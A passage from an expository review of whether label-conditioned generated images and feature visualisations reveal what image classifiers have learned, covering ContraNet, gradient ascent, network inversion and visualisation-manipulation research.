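They used the images to examine five classifiers trained on GTSRB. For each concept, such as "octagon" or "the number 30", they trained a probe, a linear model that tries to detect the concept from the classifier's internal activations. The classifier stays fixed. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if the probe finds most instances of a concept and raises few false alarms. The column for real signs gives the classifier's F1 score on GTSRB.

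| Classifier | Real signs | Colour | Shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.456 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.530 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.448 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.653 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.223 |

The probes detected colour and shape almost perfectly but did much worse on symbols. Speed limits were among the hardest, with scores from 0.165 to 0.440 for "30" and from 0.150 to 0.543 for "50". Scores for "STOP" varied more, from 0.196 in the vision transformer to 0.904 in VGG-16.

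The classifiers do seem to have learned something about the numerals. Speed-limit signs share their shape and colours, so a classifier must use some feature of the numerals to tell them apart, and these classifiers do well on real signs. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Or a classifier may recognise a 30 inside a red ring by features that do not carry over to a 30 on a yellow triangle, which would be a gap in what it has learned.

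The probes also had far fewer examples of some symbols than of any shape. A symbol may appear in as few as 15 of the images, with about nine of those for training, while each shape appears in more than 1,400. The researchers added variations and some real signs to the training data, but this probably did not remove the disadvantage.

A second experiment better tests whether classifiers use the parts they represent. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small coloured rectangle onto the left side of every GTSRB image, with a different colour for each class, so that a classifier could learn the colour and ignore the sign. The vision transformer trained on these images had an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original images, presumably because they lacked the rectangle. Yet the probes still detected colour and shape in the transformer almost perfectly, and they did better on symbols than before, at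 0.444. The transformer evidently made little use of the information it had about shape, colour and symbol.

Dankworth and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their evaluation. They measure how often a model's outputs satisfy rules such as "a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, red and marked STOP", but do not use this as their main measure because a model can satisfy the rules through a spurious correlation, without relying on the concepts in them.

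These experiments are on classifiers, but the dataset could also support a finer test of generators. Researchers could train a generator on the artificial signs with separate labels for shape, colour and symbol, and leave some combinations out of the training set. If it then drew a convincing blue diamond marked "STOP", one of the combinations left out, it would have to represent the word separately from the octagon. ContraNet takes a single label for the whole sign, so researchers can't request that combination. They could still score the outline, colours and lettering of each sign it generates separately, to see which fails first.

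### Objects at two resolutions

A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 1,024 pixels, so viewers often have to identify the object from its outline and surroundings. Photographs of airplanes tend to include sky, and at this size a grey streak on blue can pass for an airplane. On a different background, the same streak might look like a ship or be unrecognizable. Training rewards anything that makes a picture look more like the real images with its label, including a blue background. The generator may therefore learn sky as part of "airplane", although people don't consider sky part of what makes something an airplane.

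ContraNet's design makes it possible to separate an object's shape from its background, because the latent code is meant to carry over the photograph's colours. Suppose the input is a frog on green leaves and the label is "airplane". If the output is a recognisable airplane against green, the generator must have supplied the airplane's shape. If the background also turns blue, the picture will be easier to recognise but weaker evidence about shape. Researchers could cover the object in each generated picture and ask people to name the class from what remains. Frequent correct answers would mean that the background contributed much of what made the pictures recognisable.

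Low resolution can also make a generator look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues report that some of the clean images ContraNet wrongly rejected were so degraded that people would find them hard to recognize. A recognition score for generated pictures would therefore mean little without a score for real CIFAR-10 photographs under the same conditions.

IMAGENET10 images have 64 times as many pixels, so a missing wheel or a shapeless beak is easy to see, which makes the visual test stricter. The merged classes make it more lenient, because a picture that blended several kinds of bird would still pass as "bird". Each merged class has 4,800 photographs for training and 200 for testing, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 per class, so each must combine at least four of the original classes.

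Yang and colleagues merged classes to get more images in each one, which reduces overfitting. Merging also made the classes very easy to tell apart. Their classifier reached 99% accuracy on IMAGENET10, compared with 95.5% for the one they used on CIFAR-10. They attribute ContraNet's good results on the larger images to image quality and a bigger model, but the easier classes could be much of the reason.

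A year earlier, in MixDefense, Yang and colleagues wrote that their method works well on datasets with "obvious category information", such as GTSRB, and tends to do worse on ImageNet. They noted that some ImageNet photographs fit several labels and others are mislabeled, and the best classifier they cited reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet. To improve their results, they suggested a more advanced generator, more training data or longer training. IMAGENET10 provides more data per class, but it also replaces most of the difficult distinctions with easy ones.

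ContraNet has difficulty with types of dog, a problem that the merged classes may hide. Yang and colleagues argue that this is seldom a security problem, because an attack that makes a classifier confuse two types of dog does little harm. That is reasonable for a detector, but if the labels for two breeds produce the same picture, the generator has learned only "dog" from both, even if its pictures for "truck" and "bird" look excellent.

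### A lookup table that passes the visual test

A program could produce convincing label swaps without learning anything. Suppose it stores the whole training set, sorted by label. Given a photograph x and a label y, it searches only the stored photographs with label y, which we can call T_y, and returns the one whose average colour is closest to that of x:

x′ = the t in T_y that minimises ‖c(t) − c(x)‖

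Here c is a photograph's average red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose x shows a "Yield" sign at dusk, with average colour (90, 70, 80), and the label is "STOP". To keep things small, let there be two stored stop signs, one in sunlight with (170, 80, 75) and one at dusk with (100, 60, 70). Their distances from x are

√(80² + 10² + 5²) ≈ 80.8 and √(10² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 17.3

so the program returns the stop sign at dusk.

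The output is a real photograph, so it is recognisable. It always matches the label, and its colours resemble the input's, as Yang and colleagues want from ContraNet. With thousands of stored photographs, different inputs would also produce different stop signs. Someone looking at a page of these swaps would have good reason to think the program had learned what each label means.

The program would do worse when given the true label. For a new photograph of a stop sign, it would return a different stop sign in similar light, probably at another angle and distance, whereas ContraNet is designed to reproduce the input closely. So the reconstructions are the best evidence in the displays against a lookup table, which the swapped pictures do not help rule out, even though the reconstructions are weak evidence that the label has any effect.

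ContraNet's generator can hardly be storing all its training images, because it has 9.42 million parameters and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs contain about 154 million pixel values. However, it could easily store ten typical photographs for each of the ten classes, which would take up about 307,000 numbers, and then recolour and blend them to suit the input. A nearest-neighbour check would quickly reveal photographs that were copied unchanged, but it might miss the blends.

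### Mismatched pictures that are supposed to look wrong

Yang and colleagues explain that their detector is hard to fool because a picture generated from a mismatched label "always keeps the visible semantic feature of the targeted class". This is hard to reconcile with one of the detector's rejection tests, a network called Dis, which relies on such pictures looking unrealistic.

Both descriptions could be true of the same picture. It might have a red octagon and legible lettering but also a ragged edge, or patches of blue left over from the input. People would call it a stop sign, but a network trained on many such pictures could learn to spot the flaws. In that case, "faithful to the label" means only that people can tell which class the picture is meant to show. This is enough for label control, but the flaws matter for class content, because a generator that had fully learned what a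 stop sign looks like should be able to draw a clean one from any photograph.

It is hard to tell from the detector's results how bad the flaws are. Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the detector separately on CIFAR-10. A network that compares the input with the generated picture caught over 90% of attacks by itself across a range of small alterations. Dis helped mainly with medium-sized alterations and made only a limited difference to ordinary attacks overall. This might mean that most mismatched pictures look fairly realistic. But medium-sized alterations also make the input noisier, so when Dis rejects a picture, the cause may be the noise rather than the label.

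There is also a discrepancy in how the researchers describe Dis. They write that it receives only the generated picture, but their training procedure also gives it the photograph's true label y:

L_Dis = max(0, 1 − Dis(G(z, y), y)) + max(0, 1 + Dis(G(z, y′), y))

If Dis receives y during training, it can reject even a flawless mismatched picture, because a picture of y′ does not match the label y. Once the detector is in use, the only label available is the classifier's. The generated picture follows that label, so Dis would have no reason to reject a flawless stop sign paired with "STOP". Success in training would therefore not show that mismatched pictures look unrealistic.

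### What the detection rates measure

The paper's strongest numbers are its detection rates. Yang and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejected at most 5% of unaltered images, then counted how many adversarial examples it caught. The table shows the results for PGD, a standard attack that alters an image in many small steps. It also includes a stricter limit of 3% and a different attack, EAD.

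| Dataset | PGD, 5% false positives | PGD, 3% false positives | EAD, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 94.62% |
| GTSRB | 97.81% | 95.38% | 99.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 83.55% | 89.12% |
| IMAGENET10 | 94.19% | not reported | 96.16% |

These rates measure how well the detector separates matched pairs of input and generated picture from mismatched ones. They do not measure whether anyone could recognise the generated picture, since the detector can reject a smear as easily as a stop sign. Good pictures do not guarantee detection either. If a generator drew every breed of dog perfectly, swapping one breed for a very similar one would change the picture only slightly, so the detector might miss the swap even though an expert could name both dogs.

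Detection rates also differ between attacks. On MNIST the detector catches every PGD attack but misses about one EAD attack in twenty, while on GTSRB it does slightly better against EAD than against PGD. The choice of attack doesn't affect how well ContraNet's generator draws a zero or a stop sign. It changes only the altered images and the wrong labels the classifier gives them. The comparison network had also trained on adversarial examples made with PGD, which may have helped it against that attack.

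CIFAR-10 has the lowest detection rates, and its rate against PGD drops by nine percentage points when the limit on false positives falls from 5% to 3%. The detector must therefore give similar scores to many of its matched and mismatched pairs. Poor generated images could cause this, but so could unclear photographs or classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs.

In another test, Yang and colleagues used the encoder and generator they had trained on CIFAR-10 to protect a classifier that works on 224-pixel photographs. They shrank the photographs to 32 pixels for ContraNet and briefly retrained only the comparison network. ContraNet still detected 87.91% of PGD attacks. Coarse information about the class is evidently enough for detection, and a generator can supply it without drawing the details people would use to judge a picture.

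One result does connect the detector to what people see. Yang and colleagues also tested attacks in which someone who knows how ContraNet works alters an image until both the classifier and the detector accept it. On CIFAR-10, such images came to resemble the target class, so an image altered to pass as a cat began to look like a cat. They call this "self-defeat", because the label "cat" no longer deceives anyone if the image looks like a cat.

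The detector accepts an image only if it is similar to the picture generated for its label, so an image altered to pass the detector should come to resemble that picture. The altered image resembles a cat, which is some evidence that the generated picture has visible features of a cat and is not just a smear. The researchers again judged the resemblance by eye, from a few examples. A lookup table would also produce this effect, since an image altered to match a stored photograph of a cat would come to look like a cat.

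## Whether the images reveal the classifier or only the generator

The classifier in ContraNet contributes only one thing to a generated picture, which is the label it predicts. Any other function that gave the photograph the same label would therefore lead to the same picture. If C₁ and C₂ are two classifiers, x is a photograph, and the encoder E and generator G stay the same (along with any random numbers they use), then

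C₁(x) = C₂(x)  implies  G(E(x), C₁(x)) = G(E(x), C₂(x))

C₁ might be a deep network that recognises stop signs by their shape and lettering, and C₂ might be the invented classifier that only compares amounts of red and blue. C₂ could also be a person pressing a button. The generator would draw the same octagon with the same lettering in each case, so the octagon is not evidence that the classifier represents shape.

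The picture depends on the classifier only through the predicted label. When the generator turns an altered photograph of a weight-limit sign into a picture of an 80 km/h sign, a viewer learns that the classifier predicted "speed limit 80 km/h", which the viewer could also learn from the printed label. Even thousands of pictures contain no more information about the classifier than a list of its predicted labels. Such a list can be useful, for instance for finding out which signs a classifier confuses, but making one doesn't require a generator.

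Yang and colleagues train their generator without a classifier, so they could have finished it before the classifier existed. They came close to this when they reused their CIFAR-10 generator for larger photographs. The generator had first protected a DenseNet169, and it now protected a ResNet152, which has a different design and was trained on different photographs. Given the same small image and label, the generator would produce the same picture for either network.

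### Features or labels

The ContraNet overview describes projecting features back into image space, which is not how the generator works. Other passages in the paper more accurately describe projecting the "inference result" or the predicted label. A classifier's features are the many numbers it calculates on the way to a label, and very different features can lead to the same label.

The pictures depend on the features only weakly, through the label. If the features change enough to change the label, the picture changes too, but the features can change a great deal without affecting the label, and then the picture stays exactly the same.

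Yang and colleagues could reasonably reply that a detector needs only the label. An adversarial example does harm through the label, since whether a car brakes depends on whether its classifier returns "STOP". The contradiction that matters is therefore between the label and the photograph. Ignoring the rest of the classifier is even an advantage, and they credit it for ContraNet's ability to detect many kinds of attack "without the need for classifier knowledge". A detector built on the classifier's features might share its weaknesses, so a single alteration could defeat both.

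One of their measurements fits this account. An attacker who wants to defeat both systems uses one gradient to change the pixels in ways that mislead the classifier and another to get past the detector. Yang and colleagues found these gradients almost orthogonal, so progress against one system brings little progress against the other. We would expect roughly the same of any two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values, so this is only mild evidence that the networks have little in common.

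The reply is a good defence of the detector, but it means dropping the claim about the classifier's features. ContraNet can protect many classifiers because its pictures do not depend on how any of them works. To learn about the classifier from pictures, researchers need a method that uses more of the classifier than the label it outputs.

### Climbing a class score

The most direct method uses nothing but the classifier and a simple penalty. To maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², the penalised class score, Simonyan and colleagues used gradient ascent, which repeats a small step in the direction that raises it fastest:

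I ← I + η (∂S_c/∂I − 2λI)

Here η is the step size, and ∂S_c/∂I lists how much the score would change with each pixel. The calculation is the same as in training a classifier, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = w·I + b, gradient ascent settles at I = w/(2λ), which is the classifier's weights, scaled and displayed as an image. A classifier that counted red pixels would produce a plain red rectangle, even if its training photographs contained many octagons. A deep network's scores are far from linear, so gradient ascent finds only one of many local peaks. Even so, the substitution argument no longer applies, because two classifiers can agree on every photograph and still have different gradients.

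The choice of what to maximise also affects the picture. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The probability of a class depends on the scores of all the classes, so an image can reach a high probability for "goose" by lowering the other scores, without looking any more like a goose. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and found that the results "were not visually prominent", so they maximised the score instead. A viewer given only the less prominent images might have concluded that the classifier had learned much less about geese, even though it was the same classifier in both cases.

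### Images that people cannot recognise

An image can receive a very high score without looking like anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that two classifiers, AlexNet trained on ImageNet and LeNet trained on MNIST, would label with the most confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the highest-scoring image for each class. In one version, each pixel changed independently, and the images looked like television static. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

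On MNIST, the static reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations, and none of it looked like handwriting. On ImageNet, the median confidence for static was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not name the intended class of these images without being told it.

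They also repeated the gradient ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, this time maximising the softmax probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Adding a penalty like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. The earlier pictures were therefore recognisable at least partly because of the penalty.

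The patterned images still contain some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on white, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, to be classified with high confidence, an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the others. Many of the images repeat such a feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. This suggests that the classifier responds more to the parts of an object than to their arrangement.

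These images are better evidence about the classifier than ContraNet's much prettier ones. They show that AlexNet can give "starfish" a high score when the image has no starfish shape, but AlexNet may still use the shape in photographs, where the outline, the orange color and the water usually occur together.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is what classifiers learn, which is to divide the whole space of possible images among their classes. The region a classifier assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. Training doesn't penalize high scores in the rest of the region, so a search for the highest score can easily end up there.

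One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. On MNIST this made no difference even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet it cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the classifier may mainly have learned to recognise images from the pattern-drawing network. It was not trained on the recognisable pictures that people had bred with similar software on the site PicBreeder, yet it assigned 45 out of 70 of them to the new class.

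### Recognisable images from robust classifiers

Five years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, obtained realistic images by gradient ascent after changing how the classifier was trained. They used adversarial training, which chooses the weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst small alteration δ of each photograph:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

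L is the classification loss, and ε limits the size of the alteration. A classifier trained this way cannot rely on faint patterns that a small alteration could erase. Gradient ascent therefore has to make changes large enough for people to see to raise the classifier's score for a class.

To generate an image of a bird, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random starting image from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training photographs of birds, then adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for "bird". The starting image already has the typical colours and layout of the class, so it supplies part of the result. But the method also worked when it started from photographs of other classes or from hand-drawn sketches. In those cases, the new features must have come from the classifier.

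A separate classifier's confidence was a poor check on these images. Their Inception Score on ImageNet, which depends on how confidently a separate classifier labels them, was 259.0, higher than BigGAN's 233.1. But they did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often mislead other classifiers too.

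Their most informative result for this question is a failed attempt to turn zebras into horses. They used a classifier trained to tell the two apart, with a version of adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel separately. The results were implausible, and the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. A generator like ContraNet's, trained on the same photographs, might well have drawn a good horse, hiding the problem with the classifier.

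The realistic images are evidence only about classifiers trained this way. An ordinary classifier might give the same labels to most photographs while relying on quite different features. The robust ImageNet classifier was also only 45% accurate, so few engineers would choose to use it.

### Network inversion

More recent work returns to ordinary classifiers but uses a generator instead of changing a single image step by step. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) first trains a classifier and freezes its weights, then trains a generator to produce images to which the classifier gives the requested label. Unlike in ContraNet, the classifier's output for every generated image determines how the generator's weights change. Once the classifier is trained, the basic method uses no real photographs.

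The simplest design gives the generator a label and some noise, and penalises it with the cross-entropy loss, −log Q_y, where Q_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the requested label y. *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) reports that this loss alone leads to mode collapse, in which a generator produces almost the same image every time. Once the generator has found one image that the classifier confidently labels "7", it can return that image for every seven, because the loss does not reward variety.

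Suhail and colleagues therefore hide the label in a list of random probabilities, one for each class, and the largest entry marks the requested class. The generator has to discover this rule during training. They also supply a grid of zeros and ones that marks the class partway through the generator, and randomly switch off some of its units. Their full loss has four terms:

L_inv = α L_KL + β L_CE + γ L_cos + δ L_orth

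L_CE is the cross-entropy. L_KL compares the whole list of probabilities P that the generator received with the list Q that the classifier returns, using Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i). Suppose there are three classes and P is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An image that the classifier scores at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has the right label, but L_KL is about 0.17, whereas an exact match would give zero. Cross-entropy alone would be lower for the more confident answer. With L_KL, the generator must produce different images for different lists to keep the loss low, even when the class is the same, and some of those images will be less clear-cut than others.

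The other two terms make the images differ from one another. L_cos penalises pairs of images that produce similar features in the classifier's last layers, and L_orth pushes the features of different images towards being orthogonal. Both measure variety by the classifier's features, so two images could score as very different while looking like similar noise to a person.

The classifier gave the requested label to over 95% of the generator's inverted images in the analysis of its features. But the images did not look like digits or objects, and Suhail and colleagues describe them as "unlike anything the model was trained on". They also found that training images and inverted images of the same class activated different patterns of features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The inverted images therefore show which inputs receive a label, but are a poor guide to how the classifier arrives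 at that label for a photograph.

*Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) then replaced the random probabilities with lists that have a one for the requested class and zeros elsewhere. For such a list L_KL reduces to −log Q_y, which is the cross-entropy, so no term now favours an uncertain answer. The classifiers labelled the resulting images with almost perfect confidence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets, although the images still looked nothing like the training data. The weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 was therefore still present in ordinary classifiers in 2025, but these networks were small and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

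### Getting digits out of the same method

The same method can produce recognisable images. In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024), Suhail and Sethi call the plain inverted images "completely random" and add several terms to the loss to make them resemble training images. Three of these terms depend on the classifier and favour images that it labels confidently, that keep their label after a small alteration, and for which the loss has a small gradient with respect to the classifier's weights. The last two rest on the assumption that a trained classifier is more stable, and has less left to learn, on the images it was trained on.

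Two further terms do not involve the classifier at all. One penalises pixel values outside the valid range, and the other penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_Var = Σ [(I_{h+1,w} − I_{h,w})² + (I_{h,w+1} − I_{h,w})²]

I_{h,w} is the pixel in row h and column w. This term is small for smooth images and large for static, whatever they show. With all the terms included, the generator produced images resembling the training data. The researchers describe the CIFAR-10 images as imperfect but good at capturing the "semantic structure" of each class.

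One method, applied to the same kind of classifier, yields either noise or recognisable digits, depending on which other terms the loss includes. The noise does not prove that the classifier has learned nothing about the shape of a seven. The digits are better evidence, and they suggest that it has learned something. The terms for smoothness and valid pixel values contain no information about sevens, so that information must have come from the classifier's weights.

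But the information may be about particular sevens. Suhail and Sethi trained classifiers on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST images, and the reconstructions generally got worse with more training images. More images should make a classifier better at recognising new digits, so the best pictures probably came from the weakest classifiers. A likely explanation is that a classifier trained on fewer images retains more traces of each one, which would make the clearest pictures partly evidence of memorisation.

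### What an image prior can supply

The smoothness term is an example of an image prior, which is anything that makes generated images look natural regardless of the classifier. Bayes' theorem describes how the two combine. For an image x and a label y,

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

The classifier supplies p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image. The prior supplies p(x), which is high for natural images and low for static. The last term is the same for every image. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty −λ‖I‖² amounts to a very crude prior, a normal distribution centred on a blank image.

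A strong prior can conceal a poor classifier. Suppose the red-and-blue classifier is combined with a p(x) from a model that has learned to draw stop signs and "ahead only" signs without any labels. An image chosen to be both likely under this prior and labelled "STOP" will be a perfect stop sign, because the classifier responds only to red and every red image that is likely under the prior is an octagon with lettering on it. With the smoothness prior, the same classifier would produce a smooth red patch, which shows much more accurately what it has learned.

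The more information the prior contains about a class, the weaker a recognisable picture is as evidence about the classifier. If the prior is only a smoothness term, the shape of a seven has to come from the classifier, whereas a large diffusion model can draw an entire goldfish even if the classifier only pushes the image towards orange.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, used a generator much like ContraNet's, with conditional batch normalisation and a projection discriminator. But they gave it random noise and all of the classifier's scores (logits), which for ImageNet number 1,000 per photograph. Two classifiers that both label a photograph "poodle" may give very different scores to "sheep" or "sofa", so the generator can produce different images for them.

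The reconstructions varied with the classifier. Those from a robust ResNet-152 could pass for the original photographs at a quick glance and were clearly better than those from an ordinary classifier. An ordinary ResNet also seemed to preserve more geometric detail than an Inception network. The generator trained on the robust classifier's scores worked on photographs from other datasets without retraining, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised typical ImageNet pictures.

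These comparisons are informative because the generator's design stayed the same while the classifier changed. Changing the generator instead can make the same classifier seem to have learned more or less. An earlier method produced distorted images from classifier scores, and Teterwak and colleagues attribute the distortion to its weaker generator, since the scores contained the missing detail. But only the largest score decides the label, so a picture may faithfully reconstruct a dog's pose from the other 999 scores even if the pose had no effect on the classification.

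*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) combines a much stronger prior with much more information from the classifier. It freezes a pre-trained diffusion model and trains an additional network to steer it with the classifier's last feature map, which for ResNet50 has 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. The diffusion model also gets the same text prompt for every picture, which asks for "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image".

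They tested the method on 10,000 photographs by checking whether the classifier gave the generated image the same label as the original. They also tried pooled features, which average each feature over all positions. The last two columns compare the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Classifier | Same label, full map | Same label, pooled | Image quality, full map | Image quality, pooled |
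|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% | 12.32 | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 7.14 | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 11.56 | 36.21 |

Neukirch and colleagues consider the pooled pictures acceptable in quality, but the classifier gives about four out of five of them a different label. The pictures' realism comes from the diffusion model, so it doesn't show whether they represent the classifier correctly.

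The low figures for pooled features are also odd because ResNet50 calculates its label from exactly these features, so they must contain everything that determines the label. The generator evidently failed to use that information. Someone who looked only at the pictures might blame the classifier for a loss of information that happened in the generator.

Neukirch and colleagues then tested each set of full-map pictures on the other classifiers. ResNet50 gave the original label to 77% of the pictures made from SwinV2's features, compared with 63% of those made from its own. They reasonably take these results as a sign that the method is robust. But the results also mean that a high rate of matching labels does not show that a picture captures anything specific to one classifier, since all three would also label a clear photograph of a toucan correctly.

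### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

With ContraNet, different classifiers can lead to the same picture. Methods such as gradient ascent avoid the substitution argument because they use the classifier's weights, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) showed that they can produce completely different pictures for networks that behave almost identically on photographs.

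They studied feature visualisations, which are images made by maximising the activation of one unit in a network. Each unit in a classifier's last layer gives the score for one class, so its visualisation is a label-conditioned image like those of Simonyan and colleagues, but made with more refined priors.

Geirhos and colleagues modified Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, by adding what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They trained a small additional classifier E to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image that is in the process of becoming a visualisation. This is easy, because visualisations start from noise and never look much like photographs. They then built a new unit A from two intermediate units, B and C:

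B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number, say 1,000. For a photograph of a feather with F = 8 and D = 1, E is 1, so B is max(0, −999) = 0 and C is 8. A is therefore 8, the same as the feather unit. During visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Maximising A then produces an image of a doughnut, even though for photographs A responds only to feathers.

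They used copies of this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer, so that each class was shown with another class's picture. The shuffled network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, because E occasionally misclassified one kind of image as the other. With a small change to the circuit, they could also make units display an arbitrary image such as the *Mona Lisa*.

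A second method needs no additional classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 with a threshold so high that no training photograph activated them. During visualisation, these units activated and dominated the image. All 512 units of one layer produced nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

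Someone would have to build such circuits deliberately, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack may rarely be plausible. It would matter if a company wanted to mislead a regulator who inspected its model through visualisations. For ordinary research, the manipulated networks mainly show that a visualisation of a network need not reflect how it behaves on photographs.

### A check on ordinary networks

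Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar gap in an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats, and not only in the last layer. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images. They then rescaled the average for visualisations so that other layers and classes could be compared:

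s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

r_vis is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to photographs of cats as these are to each other. A value of 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of flowers or pizza.

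The value stayed close to zero through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Low similarity in the early layers is the least worrying part of this result. These layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and a visualisation may have strange colours while still showing the right shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such low-level differences would be fine. Their argument depends on the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects and where similarity was still low. The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weak evidence for the visualisations, because the method explicitly increases the activation of a unit in the last layer, which constrains the layers just before it.

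The check covered one network and one visualisation method. Images from adversarially trained classifiers might well do better, since they share more visible features with photographs. An image that passed could still be misleading, because similar activations do not show that the same activations caused the label.

### What the highest point of a function can tell

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better version of the method could be guaranteed to work. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number. Here, a perfect visualisation provides the images that minimise and maximise f, along with the value of f for each. They then ask how well someone could predict f for a new image from this information.

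Guessing that a new image's value is halfway between the minimum and the maximum can never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the first theorem, no method of reading the visualisation is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general, including trained ones. For any method, there is another network with the same two images and the same two values on which the method's largest error is at least half the range. According to a second theorem, one cannot even reliably tell whether a new image's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

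Two functions of a single input can have the same minimum and maximum at the same points and still differ widely in between. On the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and f(x) = x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second gives about 0.00003.

Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, visualising the inputs that give the highest and lowest outputs shows that both pixels matter but not how much each one matters. Suppose f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, where a is between 0 and 1 and both pixels range from 0 to 1. The output is always highest when both pixels are bright and lowest when both are dark. With only the first pixel bright, the output is a, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. Similarly, a generated octagon with "STOP" on it doesn't show how much the classifier relies on the shape and how much on the word.

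Among the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input allowed accurate prediction. This result is about guarantees, and a method can be useful evidence without one. The theorem concerns the largest error over all possible inputs, including static that no camera would record. It also covers any network with the same maximum and minimum, even one that training is unlikely to produce. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations together with real images to explore a network, though not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

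### Whether more structure would help

The theorems apply to networks we know very little about, which suggests a remedy. Geirhos and colleagues propose either abandoning the search for maximally activating images or building networks with more structure, such as ones that behave more like linear functions. In a more structured network, a visualisation would be one piece of information among several, and the known structure would limit what the network could do elsewhere.

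One such structure is a limit on how fast the activation can change. If the activation can change by at most L per unit of distance between images, an image at distance r from the visualisation must have an activation of at least f_max − L·r. Geirhos and colleagues find that knowing L can help to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but only if L is small.

A rough calculation indicates how small L must be. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If two photographs typically differ by a quarter of the full range at each value, they are about 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97 apart. If an activation ranges from 0 to 1, L must be no more than about 0.005 to guarantee that a photograph at this distance has an activation in the upper half of the range. But a network with so small an L could hardly give two photographs at that distance very different activations,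 which a classifier often has to do.

Adversarial training applies a looser version of the same idea, and the images of Santurkar and colleagues are some evidence that it helps in practice. They trained their ImageNet classifier to withstand alterations of length only 3, a small fraction of the distance between typical photographs, yet its images were much easier to recognise than those from ordinary classifiers. This is far from a guarantee. The horse classifier shows that a robustly trained network can still learn the wrong features, although in that case the error in the picture pointed to the classifier's mistake.

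## How far a human viewer's judgement can be trusted

In most of the work described so far, the researchers who generated a picture also judged whether it was recognisable, and they knew which class they had asked for. Readers of their papers usually know the class too.

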